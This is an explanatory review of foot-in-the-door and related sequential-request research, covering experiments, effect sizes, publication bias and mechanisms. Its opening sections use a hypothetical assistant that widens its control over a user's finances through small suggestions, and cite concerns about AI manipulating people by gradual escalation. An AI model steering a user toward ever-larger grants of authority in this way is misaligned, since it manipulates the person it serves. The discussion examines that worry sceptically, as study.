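# Foot-in-the-door and other sequential-request research: do small influences on people compound?

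## What does it mean to say that small influences compound?

In sequential-request research, social psychologists study how a person's answer to one request affects their answer to the next. The first well-known result, from Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without pressure* (1966), was that people agree to a large favour more often when they have already done a small one. Psychologists have since tried many variations, often in the street, on the doorstep or over the telephone. The subject now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, because an AI assistant may deal with the same person every day for months and can make many small requests in that time.

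Suppose a man starts using an assistant to keep track of his household spending. In the first week, he agrees to its suggestion that he paste in his bank statements for it to sort. Later it offers to read the statements directly from the bank, then to draft his emails querying bills, then to send them, then to pay any bill under 50 dollars. In the fifth month he lets it move money between his accounts without asking him first, which he would have refused on the first day. A reviewer who looked at any one of these suggestions would have approved it, since each is useful, goes only a little further than what he already allows, and leaves him free to say no.

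Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a similar worry about a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account of events. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating such harms, which depend on the history of use. They say their case is an illustration, not evidence that such a drift occurs.

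The same caution applies to the man and his bank account, because his story has several possible explanations. Perhaps each agreement made him more willing to agree to the next request. Perhaps five months of correct sums gave him a good reason to trust the assistant, and he would have agreed in the fifth month even if it had never suggested anything before. Or perhaps his circumstances changed and he had less time for bills. The earlier requests themselves influenced him only if the first explanation is right.

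Carry-over is the change that an earlier request causes in a person's response to a later one. Compounding is carry-over that keeps building as steps are added, so that a long series moves people further than one step does. For small influences to compound, agreeing to a small request must make people more likely to agree to a larger one, and later steps must keep adding to the effect.

Writers who make the claim do not always separate its two halves. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, moves within a few lines from experiments with two requests to totalitarian regimes, which ask little of their subjects at first and increase their demands over time. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, holds that repeated exposure lets personalised influence accumulate over a long relationship. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *reviewing the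 evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, uses the experiments to argue in the opposite direction. It counts sequential requests among the ways an AI system might manipulate people, but finds the measured effects modest and doubts that extreme persuasion of individuals is a serious threat at present. It also calls for more research on long-term influence, a question that effects measured over two requests do not settle.

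### The techniques

In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone makes a small initial request and then a larger target request. Experiments measure whether people accept the target request. Dolinski's everyday example is a wife who gets her husband to confirm that they will paint the hallway, then proposes that they remodel the bathroom too, since there will be a mess anyway. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, note that almost anything related to the target request can serve as the initial request, such as a survey, a petition, or a bumper sticker.

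The low-ball technique involves a single action. A person agrees to it on good terms, and the requester then makes the terms worse. Burger and Caputo (2015) give the example of a car salesman who settles on a price with a customer and soon afterwards pretends to discover that the car has to cost 500 dollars more. The customer is still deciding about the same car, whereas the husband in Dolinski's example has a new task to consider.

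Gradual escalation is a series of more than two requests or acts, each a little larger than the last. For example, a parent agrees to bring a cake to the school fair, runs a stall the next year, then recruits the other stallholders, and ends up chairing the committee. The man with the assistant is in such a series, and so are the subjects of Dolinski's regimes.

A series of requests can be long without escalating. In the "four walls" technique, which Isenberg and Brauer also describe, the requester asks a string of questions that the person will answer yes to, then makes the target request. The questions don't become more demanding, so any effect they have comes from repetition. An experimenter who wants to know whether rising demands matter has to separate their effect from that of repetition.

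### The standard experiment

Researchers test these techniques by comparing groups. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, one group hears the initial request and later the target request, while the direct-request control group hears only the target request. If more people in the first group agree to the target request, researchers attribute the difference to the initial request.

That conclusion depends on random assignment, meaning that chance decides who goes into which group. In ordinary life, people who have already said yes to something are more obliging, more interested in the cause, or just less busy than those who haven't, so they would say yes to the next request more often even if the first yes had no effect on them. The same problem affects studies of AI use. Li and colleagues cite a four-week chatbot study in which people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions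 the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, the study cannot show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

Random assignment protects the comparison only if the researcher counts everyone approached, including those who refused the initial request. Suppose one group of 100 people receives an initial request before the target request, and a control group of 100 receives only the target request. If the initial request has no effect, the same number of people, say 30, will agree to the target request in each group. Suppose also that 70 people in the first group accept the initial request, including all 30 who will agree to the target request. A researcher who counts everyone will find 30 percent agreement in both groups, but one who counts only those 70 will find 43 percent agreement in the first group and report an effect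 that does not exist.

If the initial request works only on people who accept it, averaging over everyone approached understates its effect on them, because the average includes people who refused. But that average measures the practical result, which is how many more people will agree if a requester uses the technique.

The problem grows with the length of the series, because more people drop out by refusing at some step. If each step loses one in ten of the people remaining, only about 35 out of 100 are left after ten steps, and they are probably the most agreeable 35. Someone who looks only at those who finished sees people who have gone a long way by small steps, and misses the 65 who stopped.

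With a direct-request control, the groups also differ in familiarity, because only the people who heard the initial request have had contact with the requester before. Familiarity alone might account for the result, so Freedman and Fraser added groups who had heard from the caller before but had not yet done anything for them. Familiarity is a much stronger rival explanation when someone has used an assistant for five months than it was after one telephone call.

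### Reading the size of an effect

Studies usually report the result as r, phi or an odds ratio. An invented experiment with 100 people in each group can show how these measures relate. In one group, 60 people agree to the target request after an initial request. In the control group, which receives only the target request, 40 agree.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient r, applied to two variables that each take only two values: here, whether the person heard an initial request and whether the person agreed to the target. It runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a complete one, with a minus sign if the technique backfires. Let a and b be the numbers who agreed and refused after the initial request, and c and d the same numbers in the control group. Then

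phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

With a = 60, b = 40, c = 40 and d = 60, the numerator is 3,600 − 1,600 = 2,000 and the denominator is 10,000, so phi is .20. When the groups are equal in size and their agreement rates average 50 percent, phi equals the difference between the two rates, so an r of .20 corresponds to agreement rates of 60 and 40 percent.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of proportions. After the initial request, the odds of agreement are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the control group, they are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. The proportion of people who agreed is only 1.5 times as high, 60% compared with 40%, so an odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean that 2.25 times as many people agreed.

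How large a result looks depends a good deal on the measure. The LessWrong essay puts the average foot-in-the-door effect at an r of about .15 to .17 and adds that this explains 2 to 3 percent of the variance in compliance, a figure obtained by squaring r. The percentage looks small, but around an even split the same r means 15 to 17 more people agreeing out of every hundred asked, which would matter to a charity or a salesman. The conversion changes when agreement is rare. With equal groups, a rise from 40 to 60 percent gives a phi of .20, while a rise from 5 to 25 percent gives a phi of .28 and an odds ratio above 6.

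### Four patterns

An effect size from a two-request study describes one step. The effect of a longer series depends on how the steps combine, which they could do in at least four ways. The table illustrates each with invented percentages of people who agree to the same target request after 0, 1, 5 or 20 earlier requests.

| Pattern | 0 earlier requests | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
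| Carry-over that fades | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Effects that build to a ceiling | 20 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Effects that keep growing | 20 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

If there is no carry-over, people judge each request on its merits, so the man in the example agrees in the fifth month because the offer is good by then.

Where carry-over fades, an earlier request does raise agreement, but the effect wears off before the next step, so twenty steps do no more than one. Research on reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, offers a parallel. The LessWrong essay reports an experiment in which the pull of a favour was much weaker after a week. Dolinski gives a reason to expect something similar with requests: people hear dozens of them every day from all sorts of people and turn many down, so it is odd that one small agreement with an experimenter should still matter days later. Yet he also reports that,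 according to meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments), the time between the two requests makes little difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. Researchers therefore need to measure how quickly carry-over fades.

Some effects grow for several steps and then reach a ceiling. According to the LessWrong essay, a reanalysis of 81 studies found that liking for a thing rises with repeated exposure, peaks at 10 to 20 presentations and then declines. The parallel is loose, because liking a thing is not the same as agreeing to a request, but the finding suggests that growth over the first few steps may not continue.

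The last pattern, in which effects keep growing, is compounding in the full sense, and it is what people have in mind when they worry about the assistant. It is hard to measure by the percentage of people who agree to a request, because even an influence that never weakened would seem to level off once nearly everybody agreed. A better measure for a long series is the largest request a person will accept, on a scale with plenty of room at the top.

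### An experiment that would separate them

A two-request experiment covers only the first two columns of the table, where the last three rows are identical, at 20 and 30 percent. It can rule out the first row, and if the researcher varies the delay, it can also show how long the effect of a single step lasts. But it cannot show what the second or any later step adds to the ones before it, no matter how large the sample is or how often other laboratories repeat the experiment.

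Even a long series of requests can't show whether small influences compound unless the experiment has the right comparison groups. Dolinski describes a French test of repeated yes-saying, in which a young woman asked men in the street to take home a 45-item questionnaire about food. Of the men who heard only this request, 30 percent agreed. Of those who first answered eight short questions, 60 percent agreed if the questions led them to say no each time, and over 83 percent agreed if the questions led them to say yes. But no group answered just one question, so the test can't show whether eight questions had more effect than one would have.

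To tell the four patterns apart, a researcher would randomly assign people to receive 0, 1, 5 or 20 earlier requests, then make the same target request to everyone. Every group would need the same number of contacts over the same period, with neutral conversation replacing the missing requests, so that all groups were equally familiar with the requester. Some people would hear the target request soon after the last earlier one and others weeks later, to show whether the effect fades. One more group would receive requests that stayed the same size, to separate the effect of escalation from that of repetition. Another would receive only the last request before the target, to test whether that one large request could explain the effect of the whole series. The analysis would include everyone assigned, even those who dropped out.

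Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent at the usual significance level, a researcher needs roughly 300 people in each group and would have to stay in touch with them for months. Li and colleagues ask for similar studies for AI systems, with baseline measurements, repeated assessments, and comparisons that change one response policy while keeping the other features similar.

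For the man with the bank account, we would compare users like him with users whose assistant did the same sums just as well for five months but made no suggestions before asking for permission to move their money. If both groups agreed equally often, the small suggestions made no difference to the outcome, even though they look like the cause in hindsight.

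## How much does a small first request raise agreement to a larger one?

In the two experiments that Freedman and Fraser published in 1966, a small first request more than doubled agreement to a large one, and more than quadrupled it in one group. Most later researchers have found a much smaller effect. The small number of participants in 1966 probably explains part of the difference.

### The telephone experiment

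In the first experiment, a caller telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, chosen at random from the directory, and said he was from the "California Consumers' Group". He asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He made the same request to a second group, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call again if he needed them. He described the organisation and its survey to a third group without asking for anything. Three days later he called all three groups again, and a control group for the first time, and asked the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

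| What happened in the first call | Women | Agreed to the visit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 36 | 19 | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 36 | 12 | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey only | 36 | 10 | 27.8% |
| No first call | 36 | 8 | 22.2% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 31 percentage points, which gives a phi of about .32. But that difference is based on only 19 women who agreed in one group and 8 in the other. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 9 points to about 52. The first request very probably had an effect, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was modest or enormous.

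As Dolinski notes, the rates in the two middle rows were not significantly higher than the control rate. This counts against familiarity as the main explanation. Doing the favour also seems to matter more than promising to do it, but a gap of 19 to 12 could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

Another weakness was that the caller knew which group each woman was in, so he might have sounded warmer or waited longer for an answer with women who had already helped him.

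### Why 79 percent is not the effect

Only about two thirds of the women whom the caller asked to answer questions agreed, and none of those who refused later agreed to the visit. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for people who teach psychology, points out that the published rates include the women who refused. Two thirds of 36 is 24, so all 19 women who agreed to the visit must have come from the roughly 24 who had agreed to answer questions, and the rate among those was about 79 percent.

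The 79 percent excludes women who refused the first request, but the control group's 22 percent includes women who would have refused it, so the 57-point difference is not a fair measure of the effect of saying yes. The right comparison is with the women in the control group who would have agreed to answer questions if the caller had asked. Nobody knows which ones they were, but random assignment means there were probably about 24 of them. If women who refuse a few questions also refuse a two-hour visit, then all 8 control-group women who agreed to the visit were among those 24, a rate of 33 percent. Under that assumption, the first request raised agreement among women who accepted it by 46 points, from 33 to 79 percent.

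This calculation assumes that the first request made no difference to the women who refused it, but it may have irritated some of them. Suppose 2 of the 8 women who agreed in the control group were the sort who would have refused the questions. Then the rate among the rest was 6 out of 24, or 25 percent, and the effect on women who accepted was 54 points. The caller would also have lost 2 visits, from women who would have agreed if asked directly but were put off by the first request. The difference for the whole group is 31 points under either assumption, which makes it the more reliable figure.

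Dolinski writes that the vast majority of the women agreed to the first request, and that 53 percent of those who agreed then consented to the visit.

### The road-sign experiment

In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser sent people from door to door. One person made a small request, and two weeks later a different person made the target request without knowing what the household had already heard. That knowledge therefore couldn't influence how the second person made the request, as it could have with the earlier caller. Residents also had no reason to feel obligated to the second visitor, who acted as if he had no connection to the first.

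The larger request was to allow a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign, which would hide most of the house, in the front yard for seven to ten days. The small request was either to display a sign three inches square or to sign a petition to California's senators. The small sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Small request | People | Agreed to the large sign |
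|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The fourth row is the most surprising. A petition about the beauty of California differs from a road-safety sign in both subject and task, yet people who heard that request were almost three times as likely as the control group to accept the sign. A stranger made the target request two weeks later, so the effect can't have depended on a relationship with the person asking.

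There is only weak evidence that the technique works best when the two requests are alike. Sharing only the subject or only the task gave no advantage over sharing nothing, so the evidence comes entirely from the 25 people whose requests matched in both. Their rate of agreement is the 76 percent in the top row, which people usually cite, but its confidence interval runs from roughly 57 to 89 percent.

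Even that range may be too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole blocks of houses to each condition and approached every third or fourth home. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, and some may have seen the small signs in each other's windows. When people in a group are alike or influence one another, 25 of them provide less information than 25 strangers would.

The Macmillan Learning blog post raises a different doubt about whether this experiment illustrates the foot-in-the-door technique at all. The technique supposedly works because people *agree* to something small, but Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they approached, whether or not they had agreed to the small request. They did not report how many people agreed, only that the proportions were similar across the groups. Some later accounts put agreement at nearly 100 percent, but the blogger could find no basis for this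 in the original paper.

The doubt doesn't affect the practical result, but it matters for the claim that small agreements lead to large ones. If fewer than 76 percent of the top group accepted the small sign, some people who refused it must have accepted the large one, and an earlier agreement cannot explain why they did. The telephone experiment is better evidence on this point, because in it only women who had accepted the first request accepted the second.

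Another solution is to choose a first request that almost nobody refuses, so that the people who hear it and the people who accept it are nearly the same group. Dolinski describes an experiment by Pliner, Hart, Kohl and Saari (1974), who gave residents of a small town stickers about cancer and asked them to wear them, which everyone agreed to do. The next day those residents gave more generously to a cancer collection than people who had not had the request. Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) used a petition for a disabled people's social club, which almost everybody signed. Two weeks later the people who had been asked to sign were more likely to donate money. Both experiments also measured actual donations, which are stronger evidence than a promise to let somebody visit.

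In one of Dolinski's experiments, people were more likely to agree to a second request after trying and failing to help with a first. A young man asked passers-by the way to a street that did not exist, and they generally thought for a moment and said they didn't know. About 100 metres further on, a woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to help the man, 58 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent of people who met only the woman.

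### The average over many experiments

Books about influence techniques describe many experiments in which the techniques worked. Meta-analyses give a better idea of the usual effect because they also include the disappointing studies that reviewers can find. Three teams published meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door research in the 1980s. One, by Beaman, Cole, Preston, Klentz and Steblay (1983), covered more studies than an earlier review by William DeJong and reached less definite conclusions about why the technique works.

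Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, estimated the effect at r = .17. They called it small "even under optimal conditions", so requesters should expect an effect below .17 when conditions are less favourable.

In the telephone experiment, an effect of .17 would have raised the share of women who agreed to the visit from 22 percent, the control group's rate, to about 38 percent. The actual rate was 53 percent. In the road-sign experiment, the same effect would have raised agreement from 17 percent to about 31 percent, but the actual rates were 47 percent or more. An effect of .17 is much smaller than the most famous result, in which three quarters of people agreed to the larger request.

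Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the request being prosocial, meaning that agreeing would benefit other people or a good cause. Consistent with this, when Reingen and Kernan (1979), in *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, asked people for information on behalf of a business, a small first request did not produce significantly more compliance than asking directly. One nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is absent, but an average drawn from charities and public causes may not apply to a company selling something.

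The effect also depended on whether people received an incentive for the first request. Burger's 1999 review likewise found that offering a reward makes the technique less effective.

The size of the first request and the delay between requests made little difference in any of the three meta-analyses. In the third, published in 1986, Fern, Monroe and Avila found that the technique works whether or not the same person makes both requests.

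The finding about delay supports the idea that a single agreement can have lasting consequences, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiments in a meta-analysis differ in other ways too. Researchers who wait two weeks between requests may also choose different requests from those who make both in one conversation.

Dillard and colleagues found no relationship between the size of the first request and its effect on agreement to the target request. This finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that small influences build up. If influence built up with everything people did, a larger first favour should raise later agreement more. But drop-out could hide such a relationship. Fewer people accept a larger first request, which lowers the average effect for the whole group even if the effect on those who accept is stronger. Suppose a small request raises later agreement by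 20 points among the 90 percent who accept it, and a larger one raises it by 30 points among the 60 percent who accept it. If refusing has no effect on anyone, agreement across the whole group rises by 18 points in both cases.

### Studies that never reached a journal

Experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, so a meta-analysis may miss many of them and overestimate the effect. This publication bias distorts the average most when experiments are small.

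In the telephone experiment, each group had 36 people, and 8 agreed in the control group. The difference would reach the usual level of significance only if at least 16 agreed in the other group, which would be a phi of about .24. If the true effect is .17 and many laboratories run the same experiment, about one in three will get a significant result. If journals print only those results, every published effect will be larger than the true one, and readers will see only successes.

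Statisticians have developed methods to estimate how much publication bias affects the average result. One, PET-PEESE, tests whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies with weak results were not published, and estimates what a very large study would find. Another, the three-parameter selection model, estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average accordingly. Both came into use well after the meta-analyses of the 1980s, so the r of .17 was not corrected with either method.

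Correcting for publication bias can greatly reduce an estimated effect, as research on moral licensing shows. Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave less well afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* summarizes several meta-analyses, the first of which found an average effect of d = 0.31, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. This is equivalent to an r of about .15, close to the figure for foot-in-the-door. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. In 2019, Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias using two methods. A selection model gave d = 0.18, and PET-PEESE gave −0.05, which is close to zero.

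The two correction methods disagree, and the foot-in-the-door literature may not have the same problem, since it consists largely of field experiments and includes many published results in which the small request reduced agreement. Still, if its average shrank by as much as the milder correction shrank moral licensing, r would fall from .17 to about .10. In the telephone experiment, agreement would then rise from 22 to about 31 percent. This is a guess, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But an uncorrected estimate from 1984 is more likely to be too high than too low.

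### Repeating the 1966 experiment

A direct replication avoids some of these problems because the researchers use the original procedure and report whatever they find. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also observe that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the one Freedman and Fraser reported.

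We would expect that last observation if the original result was partly luck. An experiment with 36 people per group can reach significance only when the effect in the sample is large, so the early successes that made the technique famous were likely to overstate its effect.

The failures in Poland and in 2013 are harder to interpret. Compliance with the requests fell between 2003 and 2013, and few techniques can show an effect when almost nobody will accept the target request. The blogger doubts that a woman today would let five or six strange men into her home for two hours because of a telephone call. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute the results to how closely the procedure resembles real life, which would make it sensitive to changes in how people live. A request that seemed merely tiresome in California in 1966 may have seemed dangerous in 2013, in which case the replication would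 not test the same thing even with identical wording.

A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence of no effect unless the groups are large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 22 to 38 percent, a researcher needs around 130 people in each group. The contrast between Ukraine and Poland in 2003 doesn't show that the technique works better on Ukrainians, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two effects are nearly the same size.

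The replication is therefore consistent with a wide range of average effects, but it is a reason not to use the 1966 percentages to predict what would happen today. A better test would use a target request that perhaps a third of people now accept, and would include several hundred people.

### When the requests get smaller

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order of the requests. The requester starts with something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they want. In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues first asked students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of boys from the centre on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Three times as many agreed as in the group asked only about the zoo.

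Dillard and colleagues found that the average door-in-the-face effect is also small (r = .15). Later reviews separated what people said they would do from what they did. Feeley, Anker and Aloe's *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* reviewed the first 35 years of research, and *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) updated the evidence.

| Review | Technique and outcome | Comparisons | r |
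|---|---|---|---|
| Dillard and colleagues | Foot-in-the-door | – | .17 |
| Dillard and colleagues | Door-in-the-face | – | .15 |
| Feeley and colleagues | Door-in-the-face, verbal agreement | 78 | .126 |
| Feeley and colleagues | Door-in-the-face, behaviour | 39 | .052 (not significant) |
| *50-Year review* | Door-in-the-face, verbal agreement | 89 | .14 |
| *50-Year review* | Door-in-the-face, behaviour | 53 | .08 |

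Foot-in-the-door research may also overstate how often people do what they are asked. Both 1966 experiments measured whether people agreed to a request, and some people who agree to a visit will not be home when the visitors arrive.

Door-in-the-face has done better than foot-in-the-door in direct replication. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 1975 zoo experiment and found similar compliance rates. Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, says his team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, compared with 72 students in the original. Participants who first heard a small request agreed to the zoo trip less often than those who had first refused an enormous one, so simply asking twice was not enough to produce the effect.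 The replication doesn't necessarily mean that door-in-the-face is the more reliable technique, because asking people to take a trip to the zoo has dated less than asking them to accept a visit from six unknown men.

Agreement to a smaller second request depends a lot on how the requester takes refusal of the first. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, asked female students in the corridors of a French university to help a charity every weekend for at least a year. All of them refused. The requester then asked for a single Saturday, and 52.4 percent agreed, compared with 28.6 percent of those who heard only the smaller request. When the requester said beforehand that he understood why some people could not accept, 31.0 percent agreed, barely more than with the smaller request alone. When he said that he found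 refusal hard to understand, 73.8 percent agreed. Each group had only 42 women, but the gap between these two versions (42.8 percentage points) was larger than the effect of the standard technique (23.8 points).

Agreeing to a small request (foot-in-the-door) and refusing a large one (door-in-the-face) raise later agreement by about the same amount on average, so a rise in agreement after an earlier request isn't enough to show that the person has moved towards larger commitments. The techniques differ more clearly in how delay affects them than in the size of their average effects. Dillard and colleagues found that door-in-the-face works only when the second request follows quickly, whereas foot-in-the-door was just as effective after a longer gap.

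## Why does one agreement affect the next?

Whether the effect of a small request could build over a long series depends partly on what the first agreement changes. If it changes how people see themselves, the change might last, and a second agreement might strengthen it. If it only makes the next request look smaller, the effect may be gone a week later, leaving nothing for another request to build on. Psychologists devised their explanations for pairs of requests, so the predictions below for longer series extend their reasoning.

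### Seeing oneself as someone who agrees

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in 1967 and 1972, holds that people often learn their own attitudes the way an observer would, by looking at what they do. Dolinski gives the example of a woman who concludes that she must like soap operas because she watches them every day, just as her husband would conclude about her. She does so only after ruling out other explanations, such as a friend who makes her watch or a company that pays her to.

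The same steps can explain the foot-in-the-door effect. A woman answers a few questions about soap. Nobody threatened or paid her, so she decides she is the kind of person who helps with such things. When the caller later asks for a two-hour visit, agreeing fits her new view of herself. Freedman and Fraser proposed much the same idea in 1966. It fit their road-sign experiment, in which the effect persisted after two weeks and with a different requester.

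If one agreement leads to the next by changing how people see themselves, the effect should disappear when people have an obvious outside reason for their first agreement. It should also be strongest in the people whose view of themselves has changed most.

Self-perception seems the explanation most favourable to compounding, since every agreement gives a person more evidence about herself, but each additional piece of the same kind of evidence adds less. Suppose she starts with no idea how likely she is to agree to a request, and estimates the probability with a standard rule, (number of agreements + 1) / (number of requests + 2). Her first yes raises her estimate from 50 to 67 percent, while her twentieth in a row raises it only from 95.2 to 95.5 percent. She would learn something new by agreeing to a larger request, so self-perception gives a reason to expect escalation to have more effect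 than repetition.

### Explanations that need no new self-image

Robert Cialdini's explanation is that people want to behave consistently. Someone who faces a difficult request remembers agreeing to a similar one, and agrees again to avoid contradicting herself, even if her view of herself hasn't changed. Over a long series of requests, the pressure to agree could grow with each agreement, provided she sees the requests as similar. But if she refused one, wanting to be consistent would also make it easier for her to refuse the next.

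Commitment is a more specific explanation. A person who has said yes feels bound to a project, a cause or, as some low-ball studies suggest, the person who asked. Some psychologists have proposed that attitudes shift in proportion to commitment, others that the shift either happens or doesn't. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, find no consensus and suggest that researchers may need experiments with more than two levels of choice to settle the question. If change is proportional, each step that deepens a commitment should add to the effect, but if it is all-or-nothing, a single step could produce the whole effect.

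William Crano and John Sivacek proposed in 1982 that people agree again because the first agreement brought a social reward, such as thanks or a smile. Dolinski adds that the satisfaction of having helped may itself be a reward. If this explanation is right, a series of requests should keep working only as long as each agreement brings some reward.

Robert Rittle (1981) argued that a pleasant experience changes people's view of helping but not of themselves. In his experiment, some participants met a child in a waiting room who was struggling with a vending machine, and nearly all helped without being asked. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated themselves as hardly more altruistic than a control group did, but they were clearly less likely to think that helping a stranger could lead to trouble. Since most weren't responding to a request, the experiment doesn't reproduce the usual technique.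 Its questions about altruism could also have missed a change in another belief about themselves, such as how much they saw themselves as supporters of good causes.

If Rittle is right, the effect should level off once people are convinced that agreeing is safe, and one bad experience could undo it. His explanation also makes influence harder to distinguish from good judgement, since the man with the assistant may be right that its suggestions are safe to accept.

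James Cantrill and David Seibold (1986) suggested that people judge a request by comparing it with an earlier one. Watching someone's bag for five minutes is easy on some days and a nuisance on others, so people have no fixed idea of how hard it is. Those who have recently done a similar favour with little trouble assume that the new one will be about as easy. In a long series, people could compare each request with the one they had just accepted, and so come to agree to much larger requests without any change in self-image. But if only the latest comparison matters, someone who had heard just the last request before the target request should be as likely to agree to the target as someone who had heard the whole series.

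Dolinski doubts that many days after a request, when a different person asks for something else, people would spontaneously recall how difficult the first request was. He also argues that just hearing the first request should give people something to compare the second with, yet those who refuse the first nearly always refuse the second. This argument is weaker, because people who refuse a small favour are probably less willing to do a large one anyway.

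| Explanation | What the first agreement changes | Prediction for a long series |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | The person's view of herself | Growth, with less from each repetition and more from larger requests |
| Consistency | The record she wants to match | Growth while requests seem alike, with reversal possible after a refusal |
| Commitment | Her tie to a project, cause or requester | Growth if change is proportional, or a single jump if it is all-or-nothing |
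| Social reward | Her expectation of thanks or satisfaction | An effect that lasts while the rewards continue |
| Changed view of helping | Her estimate of the risks | Growth until she is convinced that agreeing is safe |
| Comparison | How difficult the next request looks | Steady escalation, driven by the most recent request |

### Several processes at once

These explanations can all be partly true. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses and identified six processes that a first request may trigger: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, attributions (the causes people assign to behaviour) and reactance. Reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom seems under pressure, makes them less likely to agree. Burger argues that together these processes explain why the technique usually works,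 sometimes does nothing and sometimes backfires.

This would also explain the small average effect. If a first request makes some people feel helpful and others feel pestered, an average of r = .17 may hide larger effects in both directions. To predict the result of a series, a researcher would then have to know how the balance between these reactions changes as requests accumulate. A fifth request, for example, might irritate someone a good deal while barely changing how helpful she thinks she is.

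But an explanation with six parts can fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, a researcher has to state in advance which process will dominate under which conditions. The most informative experiments therefore change one factor and keep the rest the same.

### When people have another reason to say yes

Two experiments from the 1970s varied how easily people could explain their first agreement by something outside themselves. Dolinski describes both.

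Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people and asked them to take part in a five-minute discussion about pedestrian safety. They offered half the people $1.50 and did not mention money to the others. Two days later, another experimenter asked for a 25-minute interview about household products.

Uranowitz (1975) asked women in supermarkets to guard his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost. He told some that it was a dollar bill and others that it was his wallet. A few minutes later he came back, said he had found it and thanked them. Each woman then saw a parcel fall from another experimenter's bag, and Uranowitz recorded whether she told the owner.

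| First request | Zuckerman and colleagues: agreed to the long interview | Uranowitz: reported the fallen parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak outside reason (no payment, or a lost dollar) | 64.3% | 80% |
| Strong outside reason ($1.50, or a lost wallet) | 33.3% | 45% |
| No first request | 45% | 35% |

In both experiments, people helped most after a favour for which they had little outside reason, as self-perception theory predicts. But only 33.3 percent of the paid group helped, compared with 45 percent of the control group. If payment had only stopped people from inferring that they were helpful, the two rates should have been the same. People who had received $1.50 for five minutes may have compared the two requests and thought 25 minutes for nothing a poor offer.

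Drop-out may have affected the telephone results too. Dolinski gives 64.3 percent as the rate among people who had given the short interview. If that figure leaves out those who refused, part of the gap between 64.3 and 45 percent reflects who remained in the group. Payment would also have drawn in some people who would not have taken part for free. Drop-out is less likely to explain why the paid group fell below the control group, since people who agree to a paid interview are probably no less obliging than people in general.

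Uranowitz's experiment separates the explanations better. The women in both groups did the same small favour and received the same thanks, so neither social reward nor comparison with the earlier task readily explains the 35-point gap between the groups. But the women responded to an accident rather than a request, which limits how far the result applies. They also responded within minutes, so the experiment could not show whether a changed self-image lasts.

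### Children and people who value consistency

If the technique depends on people drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, it should fail with those who can't yet do so. Eisenberg, Cialdini, McCreath and Shell (1987) tested this on children, because earlier research had indicated that children under seven do not use their past behaviour to predict how they will act. They gave children six coupons each to exchange for toys, then asked them to give one up for poor children who had none. A day or two later, each child could either play with attractive toys or sort coloured paper into piles for children in hospital. A control group faced only the choice between playing and sorting.

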